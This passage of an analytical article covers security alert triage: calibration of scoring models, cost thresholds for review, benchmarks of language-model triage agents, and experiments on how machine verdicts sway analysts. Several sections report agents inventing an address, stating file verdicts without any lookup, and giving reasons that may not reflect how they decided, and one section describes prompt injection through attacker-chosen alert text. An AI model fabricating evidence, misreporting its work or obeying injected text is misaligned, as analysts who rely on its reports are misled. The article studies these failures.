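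In log-odds, the correction subtracts 5.3 from every score. This is the base-rate term that the sync.exe calculation started with. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the order of the queue, so a SOC that uses scores only for sorting will never notice the problem. The problem appears when someone reads a score as a probability or uses it to set a cut-off.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the general formula under the assumption that only the base rate differs between training and use. Attacks and harmless alerts must each still resemble those in the training data. A new backup program that sets off hundreds of alerts breaks this assumption, because it changes what harmless alerts look like as well as how many there are.

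The formula also doesn't correct the model's own errors. A common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from past scores to past outcomes. Phelps and colleagues proved that the usual form of Platt scaling can't properly correct even a perfect model after undersampling. Converting the scores to log-odds before fitting the curve solves that problem. For imperfect models, they recommend a more flexible curve.

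Elkan advised training on the data as it comes and accounting afterwards for how serious each kind of error is, since rebalancing made little difference to the standard methods of the time. This avoids the need to correct for rebalancing but doesn't guarantee good probabilities. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found in simulations that classifiers overstated their confidence more as one class became rarer. An analyst who wants to read a score as a probability should therefore ask the builders what share of the training alerts were attacks, whether they corrected the output for the real base rate, and how they checked the result.

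### Checking calibration

A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often attacks occur. Of all the alerts it rates at 30%, about 30% should turn out to be attacks.

To check this, a SOC takes alerts from after the training period for which it knows the outcome. It sorts them into bins by stated probability, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share that were attacks. A month of alerts at the example SOC might look like this:

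| Stated probability | Alerts | Average stated | Attacks found | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 290,000 | 0.1% | 300 | 0.1% |
| 1% to 10% | 7,000 | 4% | 290 | 4.1% |
| 10% to 50% | 2,000 | 25% | 310 | 15.5% |
| Over 50% | 1,000 | 80% | 600 | 60% |

The model is accurate below 10% and overconfident above it. Until somebody recalibrates it, an analyst should treat its "80%" as roughly 60%.

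Vendors and researchers often summarize such a table with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated and observed shares, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin. Here it is only 0.14 percentage points, because 97% of the alerts are in the lowest bin, where the gap is tiny. The analysts work mostly in the top bins, where the model is off by 10 to 20 points, so a SOC should ask for the whole table.

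Small bins give unreliable estimates of the attack rate. If 12 of the 20 alerts in a bin were attacks, the observed share is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. In the lowest bin, the model closed most of the alerts, so nobody knows how many were attacks unless people review a sample.

The check also depends on the verdicts being right. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of copies of computer memory, some from infected machines and some labelled "benign". A simple set of rules rated every "benign" copy as suspicious. That doesn't prove that the machines were infected, since such rules often react to ordinary security software. But the label came from the folder name and nobody had verified it, so calibration against it measures agreement with the folder names. Similarly, if a SOC's records show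 only whether an analyst investigated an alert, as at Sophos, the bins give the chance of an investigation, not of an attack.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In the example SOC, a model that gave every alert a probability of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help analysts choose which alerts to open. Similarly, in Santillana's tests, an anomaly detector called Kitsune had an average error of under 4 points after calibration, but it ranked attacks only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61.

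Calibration can also disappear when conditions change. Santillana trained several models on the same benchmark in two ways. When training and test data were a random mix from all the days, the average calibration error was at most 0.1 points. When the test data came from a later day and included a type of attack absent from the training data, the error rose to about 40 points for every supervised method. AUROC also fell, from nearly 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7, so the models kept some of their ability to rank, but their probabilities became useless. Correcting for the base rate couldn't have fixed the probabilities, because the attacks themselves had changed. A SOC therefore needs to repeat the calibration check regularly, especially after a large change in its network or detection rules.

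### Ranks, severity labels and anomaly scores

Many numbers on an analyst's screen look like probabilities but are not. A *rank*, for example, gives only an alert's place in the queue. One of the sets that Uetz and colleagues tested had 44 attack alerts and 9,142 false ones, which is close to the base rate in the example SOC. Their combined score put 43 of the 44 attack alerts in the top tenth of the queue, but that tenth held about 919 alerts, so an alert there had less than a 5% chance of being real.

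Uetz and colleagues measured calibration separately from ranking for this reason. When they weighted each type of alert equally in one set, their scores were worse probability estimates than a constant 0.5, though the scores still ranked the alerts better than chance.

The person who writes a detection rule usually sets its **severity label**, such as "high" or "critical", which describes how serious the activity would be if it were real. A rule for the theft of an administrator's password can be correctly labelled "critical" even if 999 of every 1,000 alerts it raises are false. For three of the eight sets, sorting alerts by severity was close to chance. Severity still matters to the decision as an estimate of the possible loss.

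An anomaly score has no fixed relation to the chance of an attack, but past cases can be used to estimate that chance. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes hospital software that raised alerts about unusual decisions in patients' care. Reviewers judged which alerts were justified, and the researchers sorted the alerts into bins by anomaly score. About 25% of the alerts in the lowest bins were justified, compared with 66% in the highest. At that hospital, and for that kind of alert, a doctor can therefore read a high score as roughly a two-in-three chance that the alert is worth acting on. A SOC can do the same with any score for which it has enough reviewed cases.

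### When a review is worth its cost

Even a correct probability doesn't tell an analyst what to do. A 4% chance of an attack may be well worth a look, because a missed attack usually costs far more than a review. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* the loss that a review would avert if the attack is real, and *c* the cost of the review, then reviewing pays when:

*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*

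If a review costs $20 and catching an attack averts a loss of $20,000, the threshold is 20 / 20,000, or 0.1%. At that level, the SOC spends $20,000 on 1,000 reviews to find, on average, one attack that would have cost $20,000. These figures are also illustrative, and a SOC has to use its own.

The alert with a score of 0.90 and a corrected chance of 4% is probably harmless, but that chance is 40 times the threshold. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Santillana points out that a cut-off of 0.5, the default in much software, implies that a missed attack is no worse than a false alarm.

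The 0.1% threshold applies to the corrected probability. It corresponds to a raw score of about 0.17 from the model trained on balanced data.

Before a model scores the 10,000 alerts, the formula favors reviewing all of them, because each has a 0.5% chance of being an attack, which is five times the threshold. Reviewing them all would cost $200,000 and avert $1 million in losses. The model makes most of that work unnecessary. The 244 escalated alerts cost $4,880 to review and avert $900,000 in losses. Reviewing the 9,756 closed alerts would cost $195,120 and avert only $100,000, so on average it is right to close them. But if each attack would cost more than about $39,000, reviewing the closed alerts would also be worthwhile.

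The threshold is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of *L*, which varies widely between alerts. For an alert on a test laptop, the loss might be $2,000 and the threshold 1%. For an alert on the server that manages everyone's passwords, the loss might be $2 million and the threshold 0.001%. *L* is smaller than the attack's full damage, because an analyst may miss the attack during the review, and another alert may expose it anyway.

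The formula assumes that the SOC can buy as many reviews as it wants at $20 each, but a shift has a fixed number of hours. If the analysts can review only 100 alerts a day, they should sort the alerts by *p* × *L* and review the top 100. Suppose that *L* is the same for every alert, the hundredth has a 5% chance of being an attack, and reviewing it averts $1,000 on average. Reviewing an alert with a 1% chance would avert $200 on average, ten times the cost of the review, but an analyst would have to skip a review that averts at least $1,000 to do it.

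The effective threshold is then 5%, fifty times the 0.1% that costs alone would give. Alerts between 0.1% and 5% are worth reviewing but go unreviewed for lack of time. A SOC should record them as unreviewed, not as benign. A manager can also use their number to justify hiring, because each extra $20 review just below the 5% threshold would avert an expected loss of almost $1,000.

### Putting the threshold on the screen

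Analysts can't do these sums for every alert, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes building them into the display. The display would show a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain the model is, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert based on how bad each kind of error would be. The paper assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold for escalation of 1/11, or about 9%.

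The study used fixed rules in place of human analysts in a simulation on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic. The baseline rule escalated anything with a score of at least 0.5. A second rule, meant to represent an analyst who trusts raw scores too much, required 0.7. The proposed rule used calibrated probabilities and the 9% threshold.

With a random forest, the proposed rule reduced missed attacks from the baseline's 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. If each missed attack counts as ten false alarms, the weighted total of errors fell by 93%. With logistic regression, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286 and the weighted total fell by 83%.

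Much of this improvement follows from the set-up. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a rule that escalates far more alerts will usually score better. The high share of attacks in the test data also helps such a rule. Judging by Santillana's counts, about 55% of the connections in the benchmark's official test portion are attacks, roughly 110 times the share in the example SOC. With attacks that common, escalating everything would waste fewer than half of the reviews. In a queue where 199 alerts in 200 are harmless, 50% more false alarms would burden analysts much more.

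The uncertainty label had no effect in the simulation. It was supposed to send doubtful alerts to an analyst even when they fell below the 9% threshold, but Chowdhury and Tanvir defined high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every alert with that label was already above the threshold.

The arithmetic behind the proposal is sound, and a SOC could use it to set its cut-offs today. We don't yet know whether analysts would make better decisions with such a display, because real analysts might ignore the recommendation or follow it without looking at the evidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment that could help answer this, in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would each judge the same alerts with three different displays.

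## How a language-model agent investigates an alert

A triage agent starts from the same alert as a scoring model, but it can search for more evidence before it gives a verdict. The verdict therefore depends on which searches the agent runs and how it interprets the results. In published tests, agents have made mistakes at both steps.

### The loop on one alert

A language model only turns text into more text, so it can't search a log by itself. A surrounding program gives it the alert, a *system prompt* (standing instructions) and a list of tools it may request. When the model writes a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues the text with either another request or a final report. The program stops the loop early if the agent reaches a limit on time or tool calls.

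Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe an agent that University of South Florida researchers built while working as junior analysts in a university SOC. It ran on gpt-oss, a model that the SOC could host on its own computers, so no data left the network. In November 2025 it received an alert that a machine had contacted an outside server, and that the traffic matched a rule for a known backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access. The agent took six steps:

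1. It searched one log platform for traffic between the two addresses in the alert and found some.
2. It looked up the server in VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security tools. Of 95 tools, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched a second log platform for the machine's internal address, which the alert did not give.
4. It looked up which device had held that internal address at the time, and got the device's name.
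5. It looked up the device in the staff and student directory, and got the owner's name.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that an intruder had probably compromised the machine and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

The last two lookups depended on earlier results, because the agent needed the internal address to find the device and the device to find its owner. Without the agent, an analyst would copy these values from one browser tab to the next. The evidence is stronger about who owned the machine than about what happened on it. None of the five searches covered which program had opened the connection, so the verdict is based on the rule, the 17 flags and the traffic records.

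Other designs leave the model less freedom. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the model picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must add a keyword search. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third call receives only that summary and returns "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "investigate further". The last of these allows one more round.

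Eilertsen and colleagues tested this loop on an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", paired with half an hour of logs from a web server under attack. They ran each of four small models 100 times. With only the alert and a summary of network alert counts, no model answered "malicious" in any run. With the searches, GPT-5-mini answered "malicious" in all 100 runs, Qwen3 in 95, Claude 3 Haiku in 94 and Gemma 3 in 81. But on logs from a quiet half-hour on the same server, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. The test covers only one attack, so it shows that searching matters but gives little evidence of how many different attacks an agent would catch.

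### How an agent differs from a scoring model

| | Scoring model | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | A fixed list of features | The alert, plus whatever its searches return |
| How it proceeds | The same calculation for every alert | Each result can change the next search |
| What it produces | A score, sometimes with the main features | A verdict, written reasons and often recommended actions |
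| Same input twice | The same score | Possibly a different verdict |
| Confidence | A probability that a SOC can calibrate | Usually a number that the model writes |
| Time per alert | About 3 seconds for Sophos's AACT | 13 seconds to 2.5 minutes for AIDA and CORTEX, described below |

The agent's advantage is that it can look for facts that nobody encoded as features. In the sync.exe example, an agent with access to change records could check whether someone had edited the scheduled job.

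The agent's stated confidence is harder to interpret. Eilertsen and colleagues' system reports a confidence between 0 and 1, which they describe as simply model output meant to guide the model's own decision. They did not check its calibration. A SOC could do so with the same kind of table it would use for a scoring model, if it had enough verdicts with known outcomes.

Repeated runs also indicate how firm a verdict is, though an analyst normally sees only one run. On the same attack and logs, Gemma 3 returned "malicious" 81 times, "uncertain" 15 times and "benign" 4 times.

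### ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced ALERT-BENCH, the most detailed test of agents on triage, in October 2026. The benchmark replays four days of recorded activity from the Austrian test networks through a working log platform. The agent gets one alert, chooses its own searches and must then escalate or dismiss it. The main sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack.

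The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three tool calls and then decided. It did best, but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. A majority vote across three longer investigations dismissed 54.2%. An agent that wrote and answered questions to verify its own decision dismissed 70.2%, and used more than six times as much text as the simplest method.

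Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed because the model mostly reinterpreted evidence it already had. In the version where the agent questioned itself, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. In another version, where the agent criticised and revised its own work, the review corrected 16 and made 79 wrong. An analyst should therefore not treat an agent's review of its own work as a second opinion.

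The sample makes these results hard to apply to a working SOC. Attacks make up 18% of it, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, which raised no harmless alerts. Escalating everything from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 98% of the attacks without a false alarm. The agents had no past verdicts to learn this from, but a scoring model trained on the same network probably would have learned it. ALERT-BENCH therefore shows how agents fail without local history, but not whether they do better than scoring models, because it included none.

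### When a search finds nothing

For many of the missed attacks, the agent's searches had returned no records. The standard loop, in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

Across the five methods, agents dismissed alerts 1,148 times after finding no records, counting each method's decision separately. In 211 of these cases (18%), the alert was an attack. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after the agent found no records was just as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

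A search can come back empty because nothing happened, because it used the wrong name or too short a time window, or because the SOC never collected the relevant log. In a second ALERT-BENCH scenario, an attacker tried many web addresses on a server to see which existed. The agent searched only for the address named in its alert. That address appeared only once, so the search returned just the original alert, and the agent closed the alert. A search for other requests from the same source would probably have revealed the other attempts.

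Missing logs explain only part of the problem. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 370 investigations under seven logging conditions, and counted only attack actions that the available logs could prove. On average, the agents gathered enough evidence to prove 44.3% of those actions, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. So the agents missed evidence that was in the logs, and their reports omitted some of the evidence they did find. The task was to investigate long intrusions, which is harder than first-line triage.

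### Dividing the work among several agents

The ALERT-BENCH researchers used their findings to design AIDA, which splits the investigation among three agents. The first requests searches and reaches a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The third judges between them or asks for another round. This third agent needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate one, because a dismissed alert may never get another look.

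In one test case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The first agent classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The second agent's response was that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA with GPT-4.1 missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless ones. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. If the error rates held in the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would escalate about 48 of the 50 attacks along with 117 harmless alerts, so its precision would be 29%.

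The 3.1% understates how much AIDA's misses matter. Nearly all the attack alerts came from website scans, and AIDA caught almost all of those. It missed four of the five that came from other activity, including one of the two that recorded an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but the two about administrator rights were the most serious in the sample. The second scenario, which included data theft and password cracking, is more reassuring because AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack alerts.

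Most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the debate. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but it used more than five times as much text. The first agent's instructions state that an empty search doesn't make an alert harmless and that dismissing an alert is the riskier decision. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network, which may also have helped.

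The choice of model made a larger difference. Researchers often combine precision and recall into *F1*, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. With the same AIDA instructions, the open-weight models scored as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
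| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.868 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.578 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The second-smallest model did best, so a SOC can't choose a model by size.

CORTEX, designed by Wei and colleagues, divides the work by type of alert. One agent coordinates the others, including one that assigns the alert to one or more of seven procedures. For example, one procedure checks for impossible travel, where someone logs in from two places more than 500 miles apart in too short a time to travel between them. Separate agents gather the evidence for each procedure, and a final agent writes the report. CORTEX escalates the alert if any procedure calls for it. This rule protects against one agent overlooking an attack, but it means one agent's mistake can cause a false alarm.

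Unlike ALERT-BENCH, the CORTEX test used investigations from real SOCs. For alerts that needed action, F1 rose from 0.66 with a single tool-using agent to 0.78 with CORTEX, while the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. Wei and colleagues report that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they compute that rate on alerts that the system labelled as needing no action. Taken literally, this means that each error counted is a missed attack. They don't report recall separately in their main results or name the underlying language model, so a SOC can't tell how many real attacks CORTEX would close or how it would perform with a current model.

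### Tests of newer models

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 135 triage alerts and 25 deeper investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 clearly outperformed older models, especially on the more complex tasks. However, each triage alert came with the network traffic file needed to judge it, so the models did not have to choose where to search during triage, a choice that caused much of the trouble in ALERT-BENCH.

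In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the research group of a network-equipment company, tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it answers. Every agent examined the same 80,054 artificial log records and rated how likely the records were to be artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a median of 96 out of 100 at its highest setting. Because the test included no real records, a model that was too quick to call data artificial would also have scored well.

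The results on effort and consistency are more useful to a SOC. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell with every increase in effort. Sol's score mostly rose with effort, but one of its five rounds at the "high" setting scored only 70, compared with a median of 87. A SOC that tests an agent only once on each sample alert could easily miss such a low score.

### Evidence attached to the wrong machine

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the South Florida agent, examined 108 real tickets from April to July 2026. The agent now ran mostly on the GLM-4.7-Flash model. For each ticket, it drafted a report that the analyst could use, edit or discard.

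In one alert, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless public website that shows visitors their own internet address. The rule fired because some password-stealing programs use such sites. As background, the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one of those programs, identified by its *hash*, a string of characters that serves as a file's fingerprint.

The agent looked up the hash on VirusTotal and confirmed that the file was malware. In its draft, the agent named the malware and described it as though it were on the computer, although nothing connected the two. The same draft included the result of a search for matching programs on the computer, which had found nothing. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

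Each lookup had worked, but the model had connected the results incorrectly. A hash can appear in an alert because a tool found the file on a machine or because the person who wrote the rule cited it as an example. These two cases look much alike in the text the model reads.

On seven tickets the agent's draft called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of the seven a clear error and the other six matters of judgement. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. These counts don't give an error rate, because analysts chose the agent's tickets and read its drafts before deciding whether the alerts were malicious.

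### Missing local knowledge

The same agent marked 40 of the 108 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which detects temporary web addresses from the internet company Cloudflare. Each address is the public end of a "tunnel" that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Both intruders and students working on their own projects use these tunnels.

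The analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The agent could look up the address, the device and its owner, but none of its tools recorded how common harmless tunnels were there, which is the base rate that Bayes' rule requires. The agent's verdict of "uncertain" was reasonable given the evidence it had, but it left the decision to the analyst.

The SOC could add the missing fact to the system prompt, but an instruction to treat all tunnels as harmless would also cover one that an intruder had opened. The agent would still need to investigate a tunnel from a payroll server, even though one from a student's laptop is ordinary.

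### Convincing reasons for a wrong verdict

The earlier South Florida study includes an alert similar to the "drop table" furniture order. It flagged a possible SQL injection that used the database command REVERSE. The agent cited the matching rule and detections in VirusTotal, classified the alert as malicious, and recommended isolating the web server and blocking the sender.

An analyst then told the agent to examine the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and it included no database command. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Its first report had cited real evidence, but none of it showed whether an injection had taken place. Banstola and colleagues' published system prompt includes instructions to inspect web traffic and not to rely too much on VirusTotal. Either they added those instructions after this case or the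 agent had not followed them.

An agent sometimes invents evidence. In the later study, a draft about a tunnel alert named a web address as suspicious, but the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. It had the right format for a tunnel address, and the analyst caught the error only by asking where the address came from. Elastic, which sells a log platform with a built-in agent, found a similar fault when it tested more than two dozen models. Some stated whether a file was malicious without looking it up. Such an answer can look the same as a real finding, but the record of tool calls shows no lookup.

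The reasons an agent gives in a report may not be how it reached its verdict, even if every statement in the report is true. A model can learn to write good justifications without learning to reach good verdicts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, built training examples from alerts that already had labels. A language model wrote 10 to 15 steps explaining each classification, and software kept the three to five that most affected the probability of the known label. The reasons can still help an analyst find the relevant evidence, but their agreement with the verdict is weak evidence that either is correct.

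### Text from an attacker

An alert often contains text that someone outside the organisation chose, such as a filename, a web address or the subject of an email. The agent reads this text alongside its own instructions, and a language model doesn't reliably keep the two apart. An attacker may therefore be able to influence the verdict, a problem known as *prompt injection*. Eilertsen et al. and Wei et al. both list it as an unsolved weakness of their systems. The South Florida agent could only read data, which limits the direct damage to a wrong report, whereas an agent with permission to close alerts could also close one wrongly.

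## How a machine verdict changes an analyst's decision

Analysts also make mistakes when they judge alerts alone, so measuring the effect of a machine verdict requires knowing how accurate they are without one. Few researchers have measured that accuracy. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 documents for studies in which SOC staff judged alerts and explained their reasons. They found one, whose four participants got 36 of 40 judgements right.

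### Right answers without the right reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues ran a larger test at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They gave 12 full-time analysts six cases that had come up there some weeks earlier, four false alarms and two real attacks. The analysts had half an hour and their usual tools, but they worked alone and could not use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

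Of the 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were correct. The analysts correctly explained what had set off the alarm in only 22 of those 60 (the paper's breakdown by analyst adds up to 23). On the two real attacks, the analysts made 19 correct decisions out of 24, dismissed the attack four times and left one answer blank.

The gap between correct decisions and adequate explanations was widest for a benign trigger, an alarm raised when developers' machines made outside connections that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one gave an adequate reason. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. All 12 recognised a routine scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner, and eight could explain it because the asset database listed the machine's role.

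An analyst's feeling that an alert is normal can be well founded, because someone who has closed hundreds of similar alerts has learned something about the base rate, even if they can't put it into words. But if a triage agent had written a page of reasons for calling the developers' traffic malicious, ten of those eleven analysts could have offered little argument against it. That may make analysts easier to sway, although Moosmann and colleagues did not test this.

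Experienced or confident analysts did not reliably give good explanations. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. Another was very confident and finished in 18 minutes, but had not looked at the detailed fields in the alerts. The three who did best compared several log fields with each other and with the asset database. Many participants complained of missing information, though nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database.

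The study covers one SOC and six hand-picked cases, at about five minutes each. Some analysts may have known the reason but written it badly. The right answers are also open to argument. The paper scores a burst of Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm, because that machine should never have sent them. If the footnote is right, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 54.

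### Working through mostly false alarms

An analyst's judgement might also depend on what else is in the queue. For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. Each played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about impossible travel, using a playbook that listed typical travel times and the risk level of each city. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

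| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole set (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Layman and Roden treat the fall in precision as a fall in performance. They suggest that people who see few real alarms learn less about what one looks like, or escalate more to be safe. But precision drops with the base rate even when an analyst's skill stays the same, so neither explanation is necessary. The group averages imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alarms when half the alarms were false, and about 23% when 86% were. If the first group had worked through the second group's queue and escalated at the same rates as before, their precision would have been about 31% by Bayes' rule, close to the observed 33%.

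The false alarms made participants about 40% slower, but there is little sign that participants became worse at telling real alarms from false ones. That may not hold in a working SOC. The session lasted under an hour, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate drop in the share of real alarms they caught. Layman and Roden also cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people were more likely to miss malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. In many alert queues, an even higher share of alerts is harmless.

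### A trial with planted errors

Microsoft sells a triage agent for emails that employees report as phishing, which means messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how the agent's verdicts affect analysts. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For every email they could examine screenshots, a list of the links and sanitised copies of the attachments, but Bono told them not to visit the links. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

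- The **control group** (52 analysts) got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The **informed group** (56 analysts) got the emails that the agent had called malicious at the front of the queue. They saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short justification.
- The **blind group** (59 analysts) got the emails in the same order as the informed group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

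The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for analysts to catch. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached a justification that suited a harmless one. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm, plus four attacks and 19 harmless emails that kept their correct verdicts.

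Bono told the informed analysts that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. Both figures were exactly true of their queue.

| Email and agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Informed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, labelled malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled benign | Cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, labelled benign (planted) | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
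| Harmless, labelled malicious (planted) | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The control group's column shows how people judged the same kinds of email without these labels. A wrong "benign" label raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% to 46%, or from roughly 9 of 52 people to 26 of 56. Analysts who saw the labels also cleared far more of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly. The differences for emails labelled malicious were not statistically significant.

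Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, but the evidence is thin. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise in wrong answers. The planted false alarms also came from only five emails, which were probably harder than the rest, since the control group called them malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless emails.

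Layman and Roden review earlier experiments in which people told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time went along with it about that often. Bono's informed analysts seem to fit this pattern for malicious verdicts, since they agreed with about 81% of them after being told that 80% were correct. But the control group, which saw no verdicts, called 75% of the same kinds of email malicious. The informed analysts agreed with about 84% of benign verdicts, well below the 95% that the stated accuracy would suggest. They still used their own judgement, though they caught only 54% of the malicious emails deliberately labelled benign.

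Part of the effect may come from the order of the queue. The planted miss was among the last 20 emails the informed analysts reviewed, and the other 19 were harmless. By then the analysts might have been tired, or used to seeing nothing wrong. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's accuracy table compares only the informed and control groups.

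Planted errors also differ from real ones. The agent had recognised these attacks, and so did 83% of the control group. The attacks an agent really misses are more likely to look harmless, and people would often miss them too. Wrong verdicts on such emails might lower detection by less than 29 points, because unaided analysts would have caught fewer of them.

### Where the time went

According to Bono, informed analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, and somewhat less on each harmless one, though the second difference was not significant. The units in the underlying table are inconsistent. It lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 seconds per harmless one, but 50.5 seconds per email overall, which cannot be an average of the two. The figures fit if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue, since five malicious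 emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes take 50 minutes. The control group's figures fit in the same way, and the percentages would still hold.

The trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, was calculated for a different way of working, in which analysts see only the emails that the agent flags as malicious and the rest are closed without review. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of the emails in the queue are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, the factor falls to 3.1.

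In both cases Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and justifications. A scoring model with the same accuracy could therefore produce much of the gain by shortening the queue, without providing justifications.

Accuracy also rose, from an F1 of 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 with a perfect agent. Some of that gain follows from the set-up, because a perfect agent never shows analysts a harmless email, so they cannot raise a false alarm. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, F1 was 0.77, but analysts caught only 70% of attacks, against 79% in the control group. That gap shrank to 4 points and was not significant once Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience. The 70% results from the agent flagging 80% of attacks and analysts confirming 88% of those.

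Unexpectedly, the adjustment for experience showed that analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others. Bono thinks this is probably because junior staff spend more of their day on reported phishing.

### Whether following the agent was a mistake

These analysts had good reason to give the agent's verdicts a lot of weight, although missing 46% of the planted attacks looks like automation bias. They knew that 19 in 20 benign verdicts were right, and following those verdicts kept them from raising many false alarms.

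Bono does not weigh the benefit against the harm, but the published percentages are enough to do so. Each queue had 19 correctly labelled harmless emails for one planted miss:

extra harmless emails cleared = 19 × (0.86 − 0.65) ≈ 4

extra attacks missed = 1 × (0.46 − 0.17) = 0.29

break-even = 4 / 0.29 ≈ 14

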